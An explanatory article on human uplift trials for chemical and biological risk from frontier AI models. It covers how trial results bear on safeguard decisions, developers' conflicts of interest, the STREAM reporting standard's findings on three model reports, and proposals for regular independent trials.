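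Those blocked questions are the main drawback of precaution. A virologist who needs an answer about a vaccine may get a refusal because of a danger nobody has demonstrated, and the company may have little reason to find out whether the refusal was necessary.

### When a trial can still change the decision

Critics can fairly ask why a company should run a trial if it will add safeguards whatever the result. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times the loss from adding them. The company should then add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. If a trial with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 8 percent. That is still above 1 percent, so the trial doesn't change the decision.

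| Power of the trial | Chance of danger after a null result | Are safeguards costing 1 unit still worthwhile? | Is a pause costing 20 units still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 36% | 22% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 8% | Yes | No |
| 98% | 0.9% | No | No |

The 36 percent in the second row is the power that Active Site's trial had to detect a doubling of the odds. A trial with that little power couldn't justify removing safeguards that cause little disruption. But the last column shows that a reasonably powerful trial can matter a great deal when the response is very disruptive, such as pausing development or withholding a model from everyone. Developers should therefore use their best trials to inform decisions about disruptive responses, which usually arise at the higher thresholds and in open-weight releases.

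A positive result can also change what a company does. For example, Amazon strengthened its protections after finding radiological uplift, then tested the model again. Trials also show which stages of an attack a model helps with, so that classifiers can focus on those stages and block fewer ordinary biology requests. The results are also useful to governments and DNA suppliers, who can't see inside a company's safeguards and need to know how much help the models behind them could give.

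The complaint is stronger against a company that never says what result would lead it to relax its safeguards. If the safeguards would stay the same whether the result was null or positive, the trial serves mainly to make the decision look scientific.

### Developers testing their own models

Anthropic decides which trials to run on its models, what result would be notable and what the results mean, and it gains commercially if its conclusions allow a release. It used outside recruiters and graders for the Opus 4 trial, which reduces the opportunities for bias in the marks but leaves those decisions with the company. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the process behind such decisions was breaking down and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5.

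AI developers still have a conflict of interest when they pay outsiders to run trials. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund Active Site's work. METR's post suggests that companies could pool their money for more trials. No single company could then threaten to withdraw all the money after an unwelcome result, but every contributor would still benefit from a reassuring one. The post also suggests that government AI institutes could run trials, which would avoid this conflict.

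The field is also small. Luca Righetti, for example, is an author of Active Site's trial, of the main standard for reporting tests of this kind, and of a study that checked companies against that standard. Because of such overlap, there are fewer independent checks than readers might assume from the number of publications, though this doesn't make the work wrong.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to compensate. Developers have good reason not to publish a detailed rubric for a virus protocol, since it could itself help an attacker, but withholding it can also hide a badly designed rubric. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer give the hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The standard's case for openness rests partly on examples from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulated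 emissions tests and Merck's concealment of heart risks from the drug Vioxx.

### What STREAM asks for and found

*STREAM* has 28 criteria for reporting written tests of chemical and biological ability. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and marked, how testers tried to draw out the model's ability, the model's scores, the human baseline and the conclusions. Developers should also state how long their staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them.

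The most demanding criterion covers what evidence would have changed the conclusion and whether the developer recorded this in advance with someone credible. In the standard's invented example, a company tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

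*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria assessed, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. The table shows the best-reported test in each report.

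| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. To limit this, two of them rated most tests independently before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object.

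Their examples show how missing details can mislead. On the standard version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44 percent and the older o1 scored 35. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer, and both models scored 59 percent, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, the model outperformed experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

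*STREAM*'s criteria don't yet cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers report how they chose the task, how they recruited participants and defined terms such as "novice", how small an effect the trial could detect, how they prevented cheating, and what training and tools the model group had. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview trial gives the size of each group, the time allowed, the structure of the rubric and the version of the model. It does not explain how Anthropic recruited the biologists or assigned them to groups, whether they had practice with the model, or whether the graders knew who had used it. Without these details, which would not help an attacker, readers can't tell how much of the difference between 0.64 and 0.37 was due to the model.

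### Results that arrive late

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during the trial. By the time outsiders could read the results for the 2025 models, developers were deciding what to do with much stronger ones.

Internal trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because the trials took longer than automated tests. It then used automated scores to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version. This is a reasonable check, but it relies on the written tests that trials are supposed to improve on.

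The METR post proposes that developers keep running quick written tests on every model, while independent teams run a large trial about every six months to check what the scores mean for real people. If a trial found no uplift from models that scored 50 percent on a test, developers could worry less about a new model with a similar score. If it found large uplift, they would know which scores to treat as a warning. The post suggests that if governments needed constant evidence, researchers could recruit participants continuously and give each new group the newest models.

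Publishing quickly matters as much as running trials often. Active Site's results appeared nearly eight months after its trial began. If a similar trial started every six months, then just before each new result came out, the latest published one could concern models from 14 months earlier. Sharing results privately with developers and governments would shorten the delay for them, but everyone else would still have to wait.

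The proposal also assumes that a release is reversible. A company that offers its model only through its own service can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows uplift, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't tighten the safeguards later, so it needs good evidence before the release.

The post's author thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a large trial, is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Setting up a trial involves ethical approval, pilot tasks and recruitment, and afterwards someone has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the model gave bad advice. Once a trial is running, though, adding another model costs relatively little.

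The author regards such trials as "first among equals", to be used alongside other sources of evidence. A trial measures what participants managed to get from a model, and outsiders may take months to develop tools that get more from it. The laboratory result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. The author thinks they were right to do so, but the trial tested only whether novices could do practical work.

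Trials of expert teams designing new weapons will be much harder to run. Experts are scarce, the work is more sensitive, and researchers have no established protocol for judging a new idea. METR's author wants pilot studies to begin now, so that the methods are ready before a developer needs them. Anthropic's "much less clear" judgement about Mythos 5 concerned this kind of threat and was based only on small written trials and experts' opinions.
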